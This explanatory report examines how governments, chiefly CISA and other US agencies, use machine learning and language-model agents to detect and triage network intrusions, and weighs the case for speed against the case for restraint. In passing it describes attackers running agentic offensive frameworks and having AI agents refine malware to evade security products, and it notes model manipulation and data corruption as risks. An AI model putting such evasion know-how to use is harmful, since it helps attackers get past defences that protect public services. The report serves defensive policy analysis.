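# Risks of governments using machine learning to defend critical networks

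## How governments watch their networks, and where machine learning fits

Governments watch for signs of attack on their own computer networks and, to a lesser degree, on the networks that keep essential services running. They use intrusion detection systems, which are software that examines network traffic or the activity on individual computers and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote, and some follows rules that machine learning fitted to past data. Since 2025, governments have also begun to use agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help with the alerts. According to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attackers strike government and private-sector systems thousands of times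 each day, and defenders have used AI of one kind or another for decades. People still disagree about when automation makes a network safer, and when it gives attackers another way in or gives staff a false sense of safety.

US law counts systems as critical if their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. GAO's examples are water, energy, telecommunications and finance. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, adds health care, transportation and national security systems. Many of these networks connect ordinary office computers to industrial control equipment that opens valves or trips circuit breakers, so an intruder who starts with an email account may end up close to that equipment.

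Many countries have a national cyber defence body. In the United States it is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA analyses traffic from EINSTEIN, the sensor system on federal civilian agencies' internet connections. It also runs an exchange through which organisations share signs of attack, and sends forensic specialists to agencies and infrastructure operators after an intrusion, as DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) describes. Its authority is much stronger inside government than outside. CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but with a private power company it relies mostly on advice, shared warnings and voluntary programmes such as CyberSentry, which monitors the networks of operators that agree to take part. Similarly, the National Institute of Standards and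 Technology (NIST) sets minimum security requirements for federal systems other than national security ones, while private organisations may use its guidelines voluntarily, as Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. Each infrastructure sector also has a lead federal agency that works with CISA on the sector's risks, according to an earlier GAO report. A new detector at CISA therefore directly changes how federal civilian networks are monitored, but the monitoring of most privately run infrastructure still depends on which tools its owners buy and how well they staff the work.

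### One connection, from sensor to response

Suppose that at three in the morning, an office computer in a government department sends several gigabytes of data to a foreign server that nobody in the department has contacted before.

The record begins with a sensor, a device or program that monitors traffic, often at the boundary between the department's network and the internet. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) describes the standard arrangement, in which sensors report to a management server, a database stores their reports, and analysts work at a console. The guide is old, and NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it, but the basic layout has lasted. Software on the office computer may supply a second record that includes the name of the program that opened the connection.

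At this stage the connection is only an event, which Nelson and colleagues define as any observable occurrence that involves computing equipment. Every login and software update that night is an event too. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, and an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system, or that breaks the law or security policy. Most of the later work is deciding whether an event is an incident.

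The sensor's log entry goes to a central security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from many sources and looks for connections between them. It might find that the same user account failed to log in forty times the previous evening. If the connection matches one of the system's rules, or looks unusual enough, the system raises an alert. No team could read all the logs, so Nelson and colleagues recommend software that filters them to an amount people can examine.

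The alert goes to the security operations centre, the team that investigates alerts and responds to them. Its members may be government employees or contractors. A first-tier analyst performs triage, the quick decision to close the alert or escalate it to a more experienced colleague. The alert usually contains only basic facts, so the analyst has to look up whose computer it is, what else it did that night and whether anyone had planned a transfer. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts in large operations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction turn out to be real compromises. It also points out that a needless escalation takes some of a colleague's time, whereas a wrongly closed alert may never be checked again, and the attack continues.

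If the analyst escalates, incident handlers reconstruct the sequence of events and search other machines for the same signs. If they find a harmless cause, such as a new backup service that the IT department switched on the day before, the matter ends there. Otherwise they declare an incident and choose a response, starting with containment, such as cutting the computer off from the network. Later they remove whatever the attacker left behind and restore the affected systems. The analysts often cannot make these changes themselves, so they send a request to the people who run the network, who must understand it and act on it. Tampere University's *Execute*, a course text on attack mitigation, describes this process as slow and largely manual, but adds that organisations often consider the delay necessary because it leaves time to catch a false alarm and assess the effect on their work. Senior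 leaders may make the decision on the gravest steps, such as shutting down a critical service.

### Signatures, anomalies and learned detectors

The oldest way to decide which events deserve an alert is signature detection, which matches activity against known attack patterns. If the foreign server's address is on a list of machines that criminals use, the three o'clock connection triggers an alert at once, and the analyst can see why. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a malicious email attachment named "freepics.exe". A signature for that name catches every copy until the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signature detection is very good at finding known attacks but largely ineffective against new ones. It also has trouble detecting attacks made up of several steps that each look harmless on their own.

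Anomaly detection builds a model of normal activity and flags departures from it, so it needs no prior knowledge of the attack. In Scarfone and Mell's example, the software observes a network for a training period, typically days or weeks, and finds that web traffic takes up 13 per cent of the internet connection's capacity during working hours. It then raises an alert when the share goes well above that. If the share has a standard deviation of two percentage points, a threshold of three standard deviations above normal would trigger an alert at 19 per cent. This test would probably flag the department's three o'clock transfer even if the foreign server weren't on any list.

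The weakness of anomaly detection is that unusual activity and hostile activity only partly overlap. A large file transfer that maintenance staff run once a month may fall outside the training period and set off an alarm. An intruder who behaves like an ordinary employee may set off none, and the activity of one who was already inside during training becomes part of the normal pattern. Scarfone and Mell add that analysts often struggle to check an anomaly detector's alerts because they cannot tell what caused them. They also describe a third method, which compares traffic with the published rules of communication protocols and can detect, for instance, a user issuing commands before logging in. Most products combine several methods.

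A learned detector is an intrusion detection system that uses machine learning to learn its decision rule from data. The 13 per cent example is a very small learned detector that uses one measured quantity. Larger detectors follow the same steps with many more quantities.

Engineers first turn traffic into numbers, called features. For the suspicious connection, these might be its duration, the bytes sent and received, the hour, and the number of other machines the computer contacted in the previous minute. Together they form a list, *x*. The engineers then train a model in one of two main ways. In supervised learning, they supply past connections labeled "attack" or "harmless", and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Alternatively, they supply traffic they believe to be normal, and the model learns what typical lists look like. The trained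 model gives each new connection a score, *s(x)*, which is higher the more the connection resembles past attacks or departs from normal traffic. Someone then sets a threshold, *t*, and the detector raises an alert whenever *s(x)* is at least *t*.

The choice of *t* is a policy decision, although it may look like a technical setting. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless connections, which analysts must then check. Scarfone and Mell report that many organisations accept extra false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. The form of training also matters. A model trained on labelled attacks may recognise variants that an exact signature would miss, but nobody can label a kind of attack that nobody has noticed yet. A model of normal traffic avoids that limit but raises more false alarms.

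One argument for learned detection applies even to attacks that are not new. An attacker who plants malicious software on an employee's computer gains that employee's permission to open files, so a permission check won't flag the access. A speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) described an anomaly detector that his team built to look for this kind of unauthorised access.

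### Detecting, sorting and responding

Machine learning can enter this process at different points, which discussions of "AI in cyber defence" often don't distinguish. It can detect attacks by raising alerts from raw traffic or logs. It can sort alerts that another tool has raised, so that people see the likeliest attacks first or never see the unlikely ones. It can also respond to attacks by blocking an address or isolating a computer without waiting for a person. A failure to detect an attack means no alert is raised, a sorting mistake means people see an alert late or never, and a mistaken response interrupts a working service.

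DHS's own records show how easily detecting and sorting overlap. Its inventory included an entry for "Advanced Network Anomaly Alerting", in which CISA analysts who receive terabytes of EINSTEIN data a day use machine learning both to refine existing alerts and to produce new ones. A separate entry covered the same two tasks for log data, and DHS (2024) later merged the two because they were so similar. The older inventory listed both at the "Initiation" stage, along with a model to help CyberSentry analysts look for anomalies in office and industrial control networks. The list is therefore evidence of what CISA planned, but little evidence of what worked.

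CISA officials said in May 2026 that the agency's largest gains from AI automation had "by far" been in its security operations unit, according to CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026). Tammy Barbour, the agency's acting chief of application management, said that automation lets analysts "do triage very fast", though she described adoption as in its infancy. The officials gave no figures for how many real attacks the faster triage caught or missed.

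Automated response predates the current wave of machine learning and does not require it. Scarfone and Mell's guide already covered systems that cut a connection, reconfigured a firewall to block an attacker, or stripped an infected attachment from an email before delivery. CyBOK's *Security Operations & Incident Management* (2021), a chapter of a reference work on cyber security, describes how tools grew from intrusion detection to SIEM and then to platforms that coordinate automated responses. How much a system has learned and how much it may do unaided are separate choices, since a plain script can isolate a computer while a neural network may only rank alerts for a person to read. NIST's current guidance, by Nelson and colleagues, treats them separately. It suggests that organisations consider automatic containment, such as quarantining malicious software, but recommends that incident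 handlers always be able to choose and carry out containment by hand.

Agents built on language models have so far drawn most attention as a way to sort alerts. A statistical detector takes a fixed set of numbers and returns a score. An agent reads the alert as text, decides which logs to search, uses the results to decide what to search next, and gives a verdict with written reasons that an analyst can inspect. Earlier automated systems could also weigh context, as Tsegai and colleagues note, but they followed a set procedure and could not fetch more evidence when what they had was inconclusive.

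That freedom makes an agent harder to predict. GAO distinguishes deterministic AI, which follows strict rules and gives predictable outputs, from nondeterministic AI, which may give different outputs for the same input. Language models are nondeterministic. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), which tests agents with limited freedom inside a defined procedure, includes this variation among its research questions. According to the National Academies consultation, when a system carries out many steps in sequence, an early error or an attacker's manipulation can spread through the rest.

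Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated attack through a working SIEM and gave language-model agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. Each agent started with one alert and had to search for its own evidence. The team tried five common designs, from a single quick pass to designs that checked their own conclusions, and every one missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. The agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. Self-checking often made the results worse, and one design corrected 16 wrong decisions on review but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The team then built its own design, in which separate agents gather evidence, challenge the proposed verdict and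 judge the dispute. This design required stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and it missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to any of these tools because missing an attack is only one kind of error. Every decision falls into one of four categories, which the table shows for the improved design of Tsegai and colleagues, with counts calculated from their published rates.

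| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to an analyst | 218 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) | 230 |
| Closed | 7 (false negatives) | 1,010 (true negatives) | 1,017 |
| Total | 225 | 1,022 | 1,247 |

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that the system flags, here 218 of 225, or 96.9 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 12 of 1,022, or 1.2 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, here 218 of 230, or 94.8 per cent. Precision affects analysts directly, because it determines how often an alert is worth investigating. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks, which was unusually high in this sample at 18 per cent.

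Of the 225 attack alerts in the sample, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and no harmless activity triggered either rule. A standing instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught those 220 with no false alarms and beaten the agents on all three measures. It would do much worse on a busy public website, where broken links and mistyped addresses produce the same class of errors all day.

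## The case for automated defence at machine speed

The main argument for automating network defence is that attackers have automated too, and a defence that waits for people at every step will be too slow to stop them. Two older arguments support it: networks produce more data than any staff can read, and signatures cannot match an attack that nobody has seen. There is fairly good evidence that attackers now work faster, but much less that AI lets defenders catch up, as some supporters admit.

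*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. CSIS expects AI to make unskilled attackers more effective and let skilled ones run many attacks at once. It argues that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can write and install fixes. It therefore wants AI to monitor networks constantly, handle lower-level alerts, carry out some responses and help with repairs. It also expects "severe vulnerability" until such defences are in place, so on this view waiting for better tools is itself risky.

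### What attackers do with AI agents

The best official evidence comes from CISA's casework. In its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the agency described attackers using software in which language-model agents carry out stages of an intrusion. It named five such frameworks, including ARTEX and Cairn. By November, CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving them at federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached.

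According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, so attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each one. CISA said the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use, or the vulnerabilities they target.

*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about ARTEX, an open-source system released in July 2026 for penetration testing, the authorised attacks that organisations commission to find their own weaknesses. ARTEX works with whichever language model the user connects. Between late September and early October, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches, and the security company CrowdStrike later recovered ARTEX files from the attackers' servers. In October, Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used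 it too. According to Vehent, these campaigns needed no previously unknown software flaws and ran on mid-tier models that anyone can download, so an AI company could not stop them by closing an account.

One case may not fit this pattern. Greig reports that Amazon suspected Chinese hackers of using Cairn to find an unknown flaw while breaching several universities in Asia.

Data on scale are easier to find than data on harm. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), by Check Point, which sells security products, counted 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them live and publicly accessible. ARTEX also has lawful users, so readers can't tell from the count how many of those systems took part in attacks. Attacks appear to be cheap. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) put the AI bill at up to $1,500 for some campaigns.

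Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) describes an earlier and clearer example of what a few people can do. Amazon found that a small group, or possibly one person, had broken into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries within five weeks, or about 17 a day. The hackers used commercial AI services to exploit simple passwords and logins that required only one proof of identity. The case supports the claim about scale, but a second login check would have been a more direct remedy than a machine learning detector.

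### How much time defenders have

Greig cites Canadian cyber officials who dealt with incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. Privileged access lets an intruder do things an administrator can, such as create accounts or change security settings. The three hours include any time the attackers spent getting in, so defenders had even less time to act between entry and privileged access. These were particular incidents, though, and the typical case may be slower.

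Other figures are harder to interpret. *AI Is Turning Cloud Break-Ins Into a Race Against the Clock*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported research in which attackers using AI cut the time needed to break into Amazon's cloud service from hours to minutes. An essay from the security training organisation SANS describes attacks that run "47 times faster than human benchmarks", but that ratio means little unless the reader knows what the task was and which people set the benchmark.

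The comparison mostly lacks figures for defenders. Neither CISA's alert nor the White House's official account of its March 2026 meeting on AI in cyber defence gives the time federal teams take to notice, investigate or contain an intrusion. Without those times, nobody can calculate how far defenders lag behind attackers or how much a given tool would narrow the gap.

It is still possible to set out what the argument requires. Let *h* be the time from an intruder's entry to serious harm. Defenders succeed only if

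*d* + *w* + *i* + *a* < *h*,

where *d* is the time until an alert appears, *w* is how long the alert waits for an analyst, *i* is the investigation, and *a* is the time it takes to approve and carry out containment. Suppose an alert appears after 5 minutes, waits 60, takes 30 to investigate and needs another 90 for approval and action. The total is 185 minutes. If harm comes after 150 minutes, the defenders are too late. A triage agent that cut waiting and investigation to 5 minutes in all would bring the total down to 100, which is soon enough.

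If harm comes after 45 minutes instead, the same agent no longer helps, because approval and action alone take 90 minutes. Only faster containment can prevent the harm, whether software acts by itself or people have made the decision beforehand. The speed argument can therefore justify different measures, depending on which step is slowest. It favours automated triage if alerts wait for hours, and automated response if requests wait with the people who run the network.

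CISA's own advice deals with the second problem without machine learning. It tells organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident, and to rehearse their plans. Its other advice is also conventional: remove systems from the open internet where possible, install security updates promptly, use login methods that resist phishing, limit each account's permissions and divide networks into separate parts. CISA does ask defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, but the alert does not tell them to adopt AI.

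### More data than people can read

The second argument predates AI attackers. DHS made it in the archived version of its AI inventory, when it explained why CISA's analysts needed help with terabytes of data a day. It said that manually written alerts and ready-made tools that connected related events were common but "not comprehensive". DHS argued that software, given enough training data and time, could identify many attacks probabilistically.

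Tsegai and colleagues reported that large security operations centres process tens of thousands of alerts a day. If analysts spent five minutes on each of 20,000 alerts, the work would take about 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, every day. Few organisations could pay for that many analysts. CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

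More attacks make this worse even if each one is no faster than before. Greig cites incident response firms that told Reuters they had seen between 30 and 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than last year. The firms' figures don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest. But even a 30 per cent increase would push a team that already spends 80 per cent of its time on incidents to 104 per cent, and its backlog would grow every day.

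Supporters want software to combine evidence as well as read it faster. Vehent points out that the ARTEX campaigns relied on legitimate tools already present in the victims' systems, so a single action often looks like ordinary work. He recommends combining several weak signals to estimate how likely an attack is. Suppose three signs are each ten times more likely during an attack than in normal activity. If they are independent, seeing all three is a thousand times more likely during an attack. Signs on a real network are rarely independent, because one software update can produce all three at once. Even so, by combining signs, a machine that compares every log may notice an attack that an analyst looking at one alert would miss.

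Claims about the size of the benefit are less rigorous. FedTech (2025), a trade magazine for federal technology staff, wrote that AI can scan terabytes in seconds and reveal weaknesses that an analyst might need "days or weeks" to find, but it cited no test to support the comparison. Fast scanning is also the easier part of the job, and it shortens a response only if the resulting alerts are accurate enough to act on.

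### Attacks that no signature describes

Signature detection can only recognise attacks that someone has already seen. Supporters of learned detection argue that this weakness matters more now that AI models can find unknown flaws. CSIS gives the example of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that found and exploited previously unseen flaws in long-established software. The first attack through such a flaw has no signature, but a detector that has learned normal behaviour may still flag what the intruder does next, such as sending an unusual amount of data abroad. In its alert, CISA similarly advises defenders to examine outgoing traffic that departs from a system's normal operations.

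The attacks of autumn 2026 give this argument less support than the other two. If attackers are mostly using known techniques against known weaknesses, updated signatures and prompt repairs should stop many of the attacks. In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Amazon executives say that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces. Signatures can match those traces, at least until the attackers change their tools. The attackers' use of ordinary accounts and programs is a better reason to look for unusual behaviour.

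This could change quickly if more attackers obtain models that discover flaws, though defenders can use the same models. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) expects AI to help more people find vulnerabilities and to free experts for harder problems, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much AI will improve attack compared with defence.

### What the US government has decided

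The White House has accepted the case in principle. It released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on 6 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The strategy commits the administration to bringing AI-based security tools into federal networks to protect them and discourage large-scale intrusion. It also promises AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive threat actors" and rapid adoption of AI agents in ways that "securely scale" network defence and disruption.

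These statements set a direction, but the White House attached no deadline, budget or target detection rate to them and left action and resources to later policy documents. Washington Technology's *Trump's new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026) noted that the strategy is much shorter than its predecessors, which ran to 40 pages in 2018 and 39 in 2023. The new strategy's section on critical infrastructure doesn't mention AI. CSIS points instead to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for AI tools to defend infrastructure and required those tools to be secure and robust.

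Five days after the strategy appeared, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and technology, brought agency security leaders and technology companies together at the White House complex. According to OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense* (2026), the aim was "targeted response at machine speed". Staff from a handful of agencies described their work. Many agencies rely on commercial products with built-in AI, while some add AI to systems they developed themselves. An agency can therefore start using machine learning simply because a supplier has updated its product.

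OMB published six takeaways, and most of them were conditions or cautions:

- Agencies still have uneven basic security, and this limits what AI can do for them. They need to know which devices they own, manage identities and settings well, and check every request for access wherever it comes from.
- AI will have to work with data that stays in separate agencies, because a single central store will not be enough.
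- New tools must fit into a mixture of old and modern systems.
- Human oversight remains critical. AI often works best when it strengthens skilled operators, though agencies also have a chance to reorganise how they monitor networks.
- Agencies need faster purchasing and faster security approval, including continuous approval in place of occasional reviews, while keeping appropriate oversight.
- AI brings new vulnerabilities, including manipulation of models, gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and corrupted data. Agencies should respond with testing, red teams and continuous monitoring.

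The last two takeaways are difficult to satisfy together. Testing a detector thoroughly takes time, and an agency that buys quickly because attackers are fast may skip it. The first takeaway also qualifies the speed argument, because software cannot isolate a compromised computer that the agency doesn't know it owns. OMB's account contains no detection rates or response times. Companies demonstrated their products after the discussion, but such demonstrations are weak evidence of how a tool will perform on an agency's own network.

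### What CISA already uses

The public record of CISA's AI consists mostly of descriptions of the tools. Ten of the twelve entries in the agency's section of the archived DHS inventory were at the "Initiation" stage, including tools for forensic investigation, incident reports and malware analysis. The two in operation supported the agency's exchange of threat information. One scored how much recipients could trust a shared sign of attack, and the other looked for personal information in submissions and passed possible cases to a person for review. Neither detected intrusions, and none of the twelve entries included an error rate.

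DHS later improved the list. In December 2024, it said it now separated funded and approved uses from those that were only ideas or research. It had also widened its checks on the accuracy of entries, as GAO recorded when following up its audit. By January 2025, CISA had 15 entries (DHS, 2025). The latest inventory, covering 2025 and published in January 2026, is mainly about other work. Customs and Border Protection reported 83 uses and Immigration and Customs Enforcement 51, together more than half of the department's total, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

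The claim that AI has already made CISA faster rests mainly on remarks by the officials who praised its effect on triage in May 2026. They spoke at a public-sector event run for UiPath, a company that sells automation software, and gave no before-and-after times. One of them, Tammy Barbour, also said that CISA still struggled with old workflows and systems that needed modernising, CyberScoop reported. Lauren Wind, the acting deputy chief technology officer, thought the agency was "pretty good" on generative AI but that everyone was still catching up with industry on agents.

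CISA has also gained access to a much more capable model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept it from general release because it can find and exploit flaws, and gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations to test. In April 2026 CISA was not among them, although other government agencies were using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By June, officials had considered letting CISA use it to scan federal agencies' networks, according to Kelley's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). A week later, two anonymous sources confirmed that the agency had full access, and one of them, a US official, said the White House had still not set clear parameters for its use (Defense One, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026).

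By July, CISA was using Mythos to search government code for vulnerabilities, according to three people interviewed by Reuters (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code, sources*). CPO Magazine reported that the team that assesses other agencies' security was doing the work and had found a "large number" of flaws. CISA had not confirmed this publicly, and the sources gave no count. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported that Mythos Preview was more productive than earlier models on AWS's own critical code and needed less guidance from engineers.

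Searching code for flaws, unlike watching a network, removes ways in before an attacker arrives. It can therefore help even when human response is slow, but it does not catch an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Its benefit also depends on how quickly agencies repair the flaws the model finds. CSIS likewise distinguishes finding flaws from fixing them. It concludes that prototypes and early deployments show AI can speed up monitoring and some repairs, but that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings.

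## The case for restraint

Commentators often conflate two arguments for restraint in automating network defence. One is that machine learning is poorly suited to intrusion detection, so governments should put off buying learned detectors and first spend on basic measures such as prompt security updates and stronger logins. The other is that governments can use automated defences, including learned detectors, but should limit what these do without a person's approval.

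### Why intrusion detection is hard for machine learning

Sommer and Paxson (2010) gave the classic version of the first argument in *Outside the Closed World*. They wanted to explain why academics had published so many machine-learning detectors while network operators used so few. They argued that finding attacks differs from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded, such as filtering spam, recommending products and reading printed text.

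Machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its examples. A spam filter learns from many junk and legitimate messages, then decides which group a new message is closer to. An anomaly detector usually has examples of normal traffic only. Sommer and Paxson plotted network sessions by duration and volume of data, so that normal ones formed clusters and the rest stood out. This works only if the training data cover every kind of normal session, which is the "closed world" of their paper's title, but real networks keep producing new kinds of harmless sessions. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is better at finding variants of known attacks than at finding new ones. If they are right, catching attacks that no signature describes is one of the weaker reasons to buy a learned detector.

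Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, and an engineer can tune a spam filter to let some junk through because a missed message does little harm. In intrusion detection, a false alarm uses up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can compromise a whole organisation. A detector that examined 10 million harmless events a day with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would raise 10,000 false alarms a day.

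Even a correct anomaly alert shows only that traffic is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. The answer depends partly on local policy, which the traffic doesn't show. For example, a university may allow file-sharing software that a ministry forbids.

Network traffic is also far more variable than people expect. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that even basic quantities, such as bandwidth use and connection length, can vary widely over periods from seconds to hours. Averaging over longer periods gives steadier figures but can hide a short attack.

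The last difficulty they described was testing. Organisations rarely publish real traffic because it contains private communications, so the field had relied on a few public datasets that were already about a decade old. Artificial traffic lacks the variety of real traffic. A good score may also come from an accident in the data, as in the old story they retold about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had learned to recognise the weather. Later experiments have tested how well learned detectors' scores hold up on live networks.

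Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful, but they advised researchers to choose a narrow target, decide in advance how much harm errors would do, and find out why a detector flags particular activity. By this advice, a tool that looks only for large unexplained transfers out of a payroll database is much more likely to work than one that looks for anything odd across a whole ministry.

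Part of the argument is out of date. Many federal agencies now use commercial products with built-in AI, so operators no longer avoid it, though wide use doesn't show that the products are accurate. Language-model agents may narrow the semantic gap, because they can look up context and explain a verdict in words, although the explanation may be wrong. The paper also now seems to understate the risk of evasion. Sommer and Paxson thought sophisticated evasion was a small risk for many networks, because tailoring an attack to a particular detector took skill and most attackers hit whatever was vulnerable. GAO describes a June 2026 investigation into an attacker who had set several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine ways to evade them. If agents do that work, tailoring an attack no longer takes much skill.

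### Basic measures first

The current argument for putting basic security first starts from how attackers get in. Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, reports remarks by Jason Bilnoski, deputy assistant director of the FBI's cyber division, at a conference in September. Bilnoski described an "exponential increase" in attackers' use of AI and expected it to continue, but he said AI isn't doing anything that attention to the basics wouldn't prevent. The FBI promotes ten basic controls, including logins that require more than one proof of identity, and its investigators keep finding that victims had neglected such measures, even in cases involving AI.

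The AI-assisted firewall break-ins that Amazon found relied on weak logins, which fits this account. The advice in CISA's November alert also fits, since it is mostly conventional.

The FBI's evidence is biased toward intrusions that somebody noticed, though, and an intruder who enters through an unknown flaw and stays quiet is less likely to be noticed. Bilnoski gave no figure for the share of cases that the ten controls would have stopped, and in hindsight people tend to overestimate what a control would have prevented.

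However, security officials have urged these measures for decades and organisations still haven't carried them out. The National Academies consultation offers a partial explanation. When organisations rushed to connect their computers to the internet in the late 1990s, they often put off security because it was hard to measure, while new capabilities were easy to demonstrate. Security improved after large breaches, and with the help of reporting rules, professional training and cyber insurance. An agency that plans its defence around perfect basic security may therefore be planning for conditions it will never reach.

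Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 100 serious attempts on an agency in a year, and 80 of them rely on known flaws or weak logins. If the agency fixes 90 per cent of those weaknesses, 28 attempts succeed. If it buys a detector instead, and staff use it to stop half of all intruders in time, 50 succeed. But if the agency fixes only half of the weaknesses, 60 attempts succeed, and the detector would have been the better purchase. With these figures, the two options are equal when the agency fixes 62.5 per cent of the weaknesses, so the better choice depends on how many it will actually fix.

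Doing both is better still. If 90 per cent of the openings are closed and the detector is running, 14 attempts succeed. The detector also has fewer intruders to find, but because real attacks are rarer, a larger share of its alerts are false.

The basics may now need automation. Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official, said at the same conference that organisations can no longer install updates once a quarter and must do so continuously, according to risk. With quarterly updates, a fix that appears at a random moment waits about 45 days on average. Ferranti wants organisations to trust their systems to work as fast as AI finds flaws. The National Academies consultation lists installing updates among the defensive tasks that are hard to speed up, because teams have to coordinate and a careless update can break a working service. The FBI is pursuing AI as well as the basics. Its new cyber strategy,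 released the day after these remarks, promises AI tools to triage large datasets and rapid adoption of AI agents.

### GAO's options for limiting automation

The second argument for restraint concerns permissions. GAO's technology assessment, published on 20 November 2026, contains several proposals for restricting them. GAO staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people from government, universities and industry, and held a meeting of experts over several days. They drew the policy goals partly from executive orders, national strategies, federal laws and GAO's own list of high-risk government activities. They set out 16 options for legislators, agencies, standards bodies and companies to consider. This process is a good way to collect experienced people's concerns and ideas, but it can't show how much harm any option would prevent. Measuring that would take trials or records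 from agencies that have tried the option.

Seven of the options concern how organisations should govern AI tools, and one of these is to require human authorisation for "consequential" cybersecurity actions that an AI system initiates. The effect of this rule depends almost entirely on which actions count as consequential. Blocking one foreign address for an hour inconveniences few people, but isolating the server that holds a hospital's records can delay treatment. An agency that doesn't list the consequential actions in advance will probably either send every action for approval or learn only after a mistake which ones needed it.

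Another option is to prepare a deterministic fallback for critical functions, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures whose behaviour the organisation can predict. GAO describes using it when the AI system is unavailable, when it fails, or when its results are inconsistent with its intended use. Staff will notice an outage quickly, but they may not notice a detector that keeps running while it misses attacks, so the third case needs separate checks. To keep the fallback working, staff must also update its signatures and remember how to investigate by hand, which strengthens the case for GAO's separate option of sustaining staff skills in current practices.

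GAO also suggests validating the output of AI security tools before and during deployment, but both GAO and the National Academies note that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI attacks or defends. An agency can still test a tool itself by replaying past intrusions through it and counting how many it misses. That would reveal weaknesses on familiar attacks, but the result would be hard to compare with another agency's.

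The strictest option would restrict autonomous and nondeterministic AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it. Without accepted criteria for certification, a temporary restriction could last for years. Determinism is also a weaker protection than it sounds, because a rule that wrongly blocks a hospital's records server will block it every time. Engineers can find and fix a repeatable mistake more easily than an erratic one, but either mistake cuts off the hospital's access to its records.

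Advocates of restraint put great weight on predictability, and the National Academies consultation by Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna explains why. Generative AI has no clear guarantees about its behaviour, and even experts may be unable to predict or explain what it does in some situations. Bliss, England and Vigna warn that this can lead users to trust it too much, that attackers could exploit automated decisions, and that organisations will struggle to design procedures around tools whose limits keep changing.

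Yet the consultation also contains one of the strongest warnings against waiting. It was not meant to give formal recommendations, but its National Academies executive summary concludes that failing to adopt AI defences would leave vital infrastructure exposed to attacks on a scale that people cannot handle. The summary predicts that attackers will benefit first, because software can speed up finding flaws and writing deceptive messages more easily than checking alerts and coordinating a response. In the longer run, it says, defenders may gain an advantage because they can examine their own systems far more thoroughly than outsiders can. That would depend on sustained investment and coordination, which the summary does not predict governments will provide.

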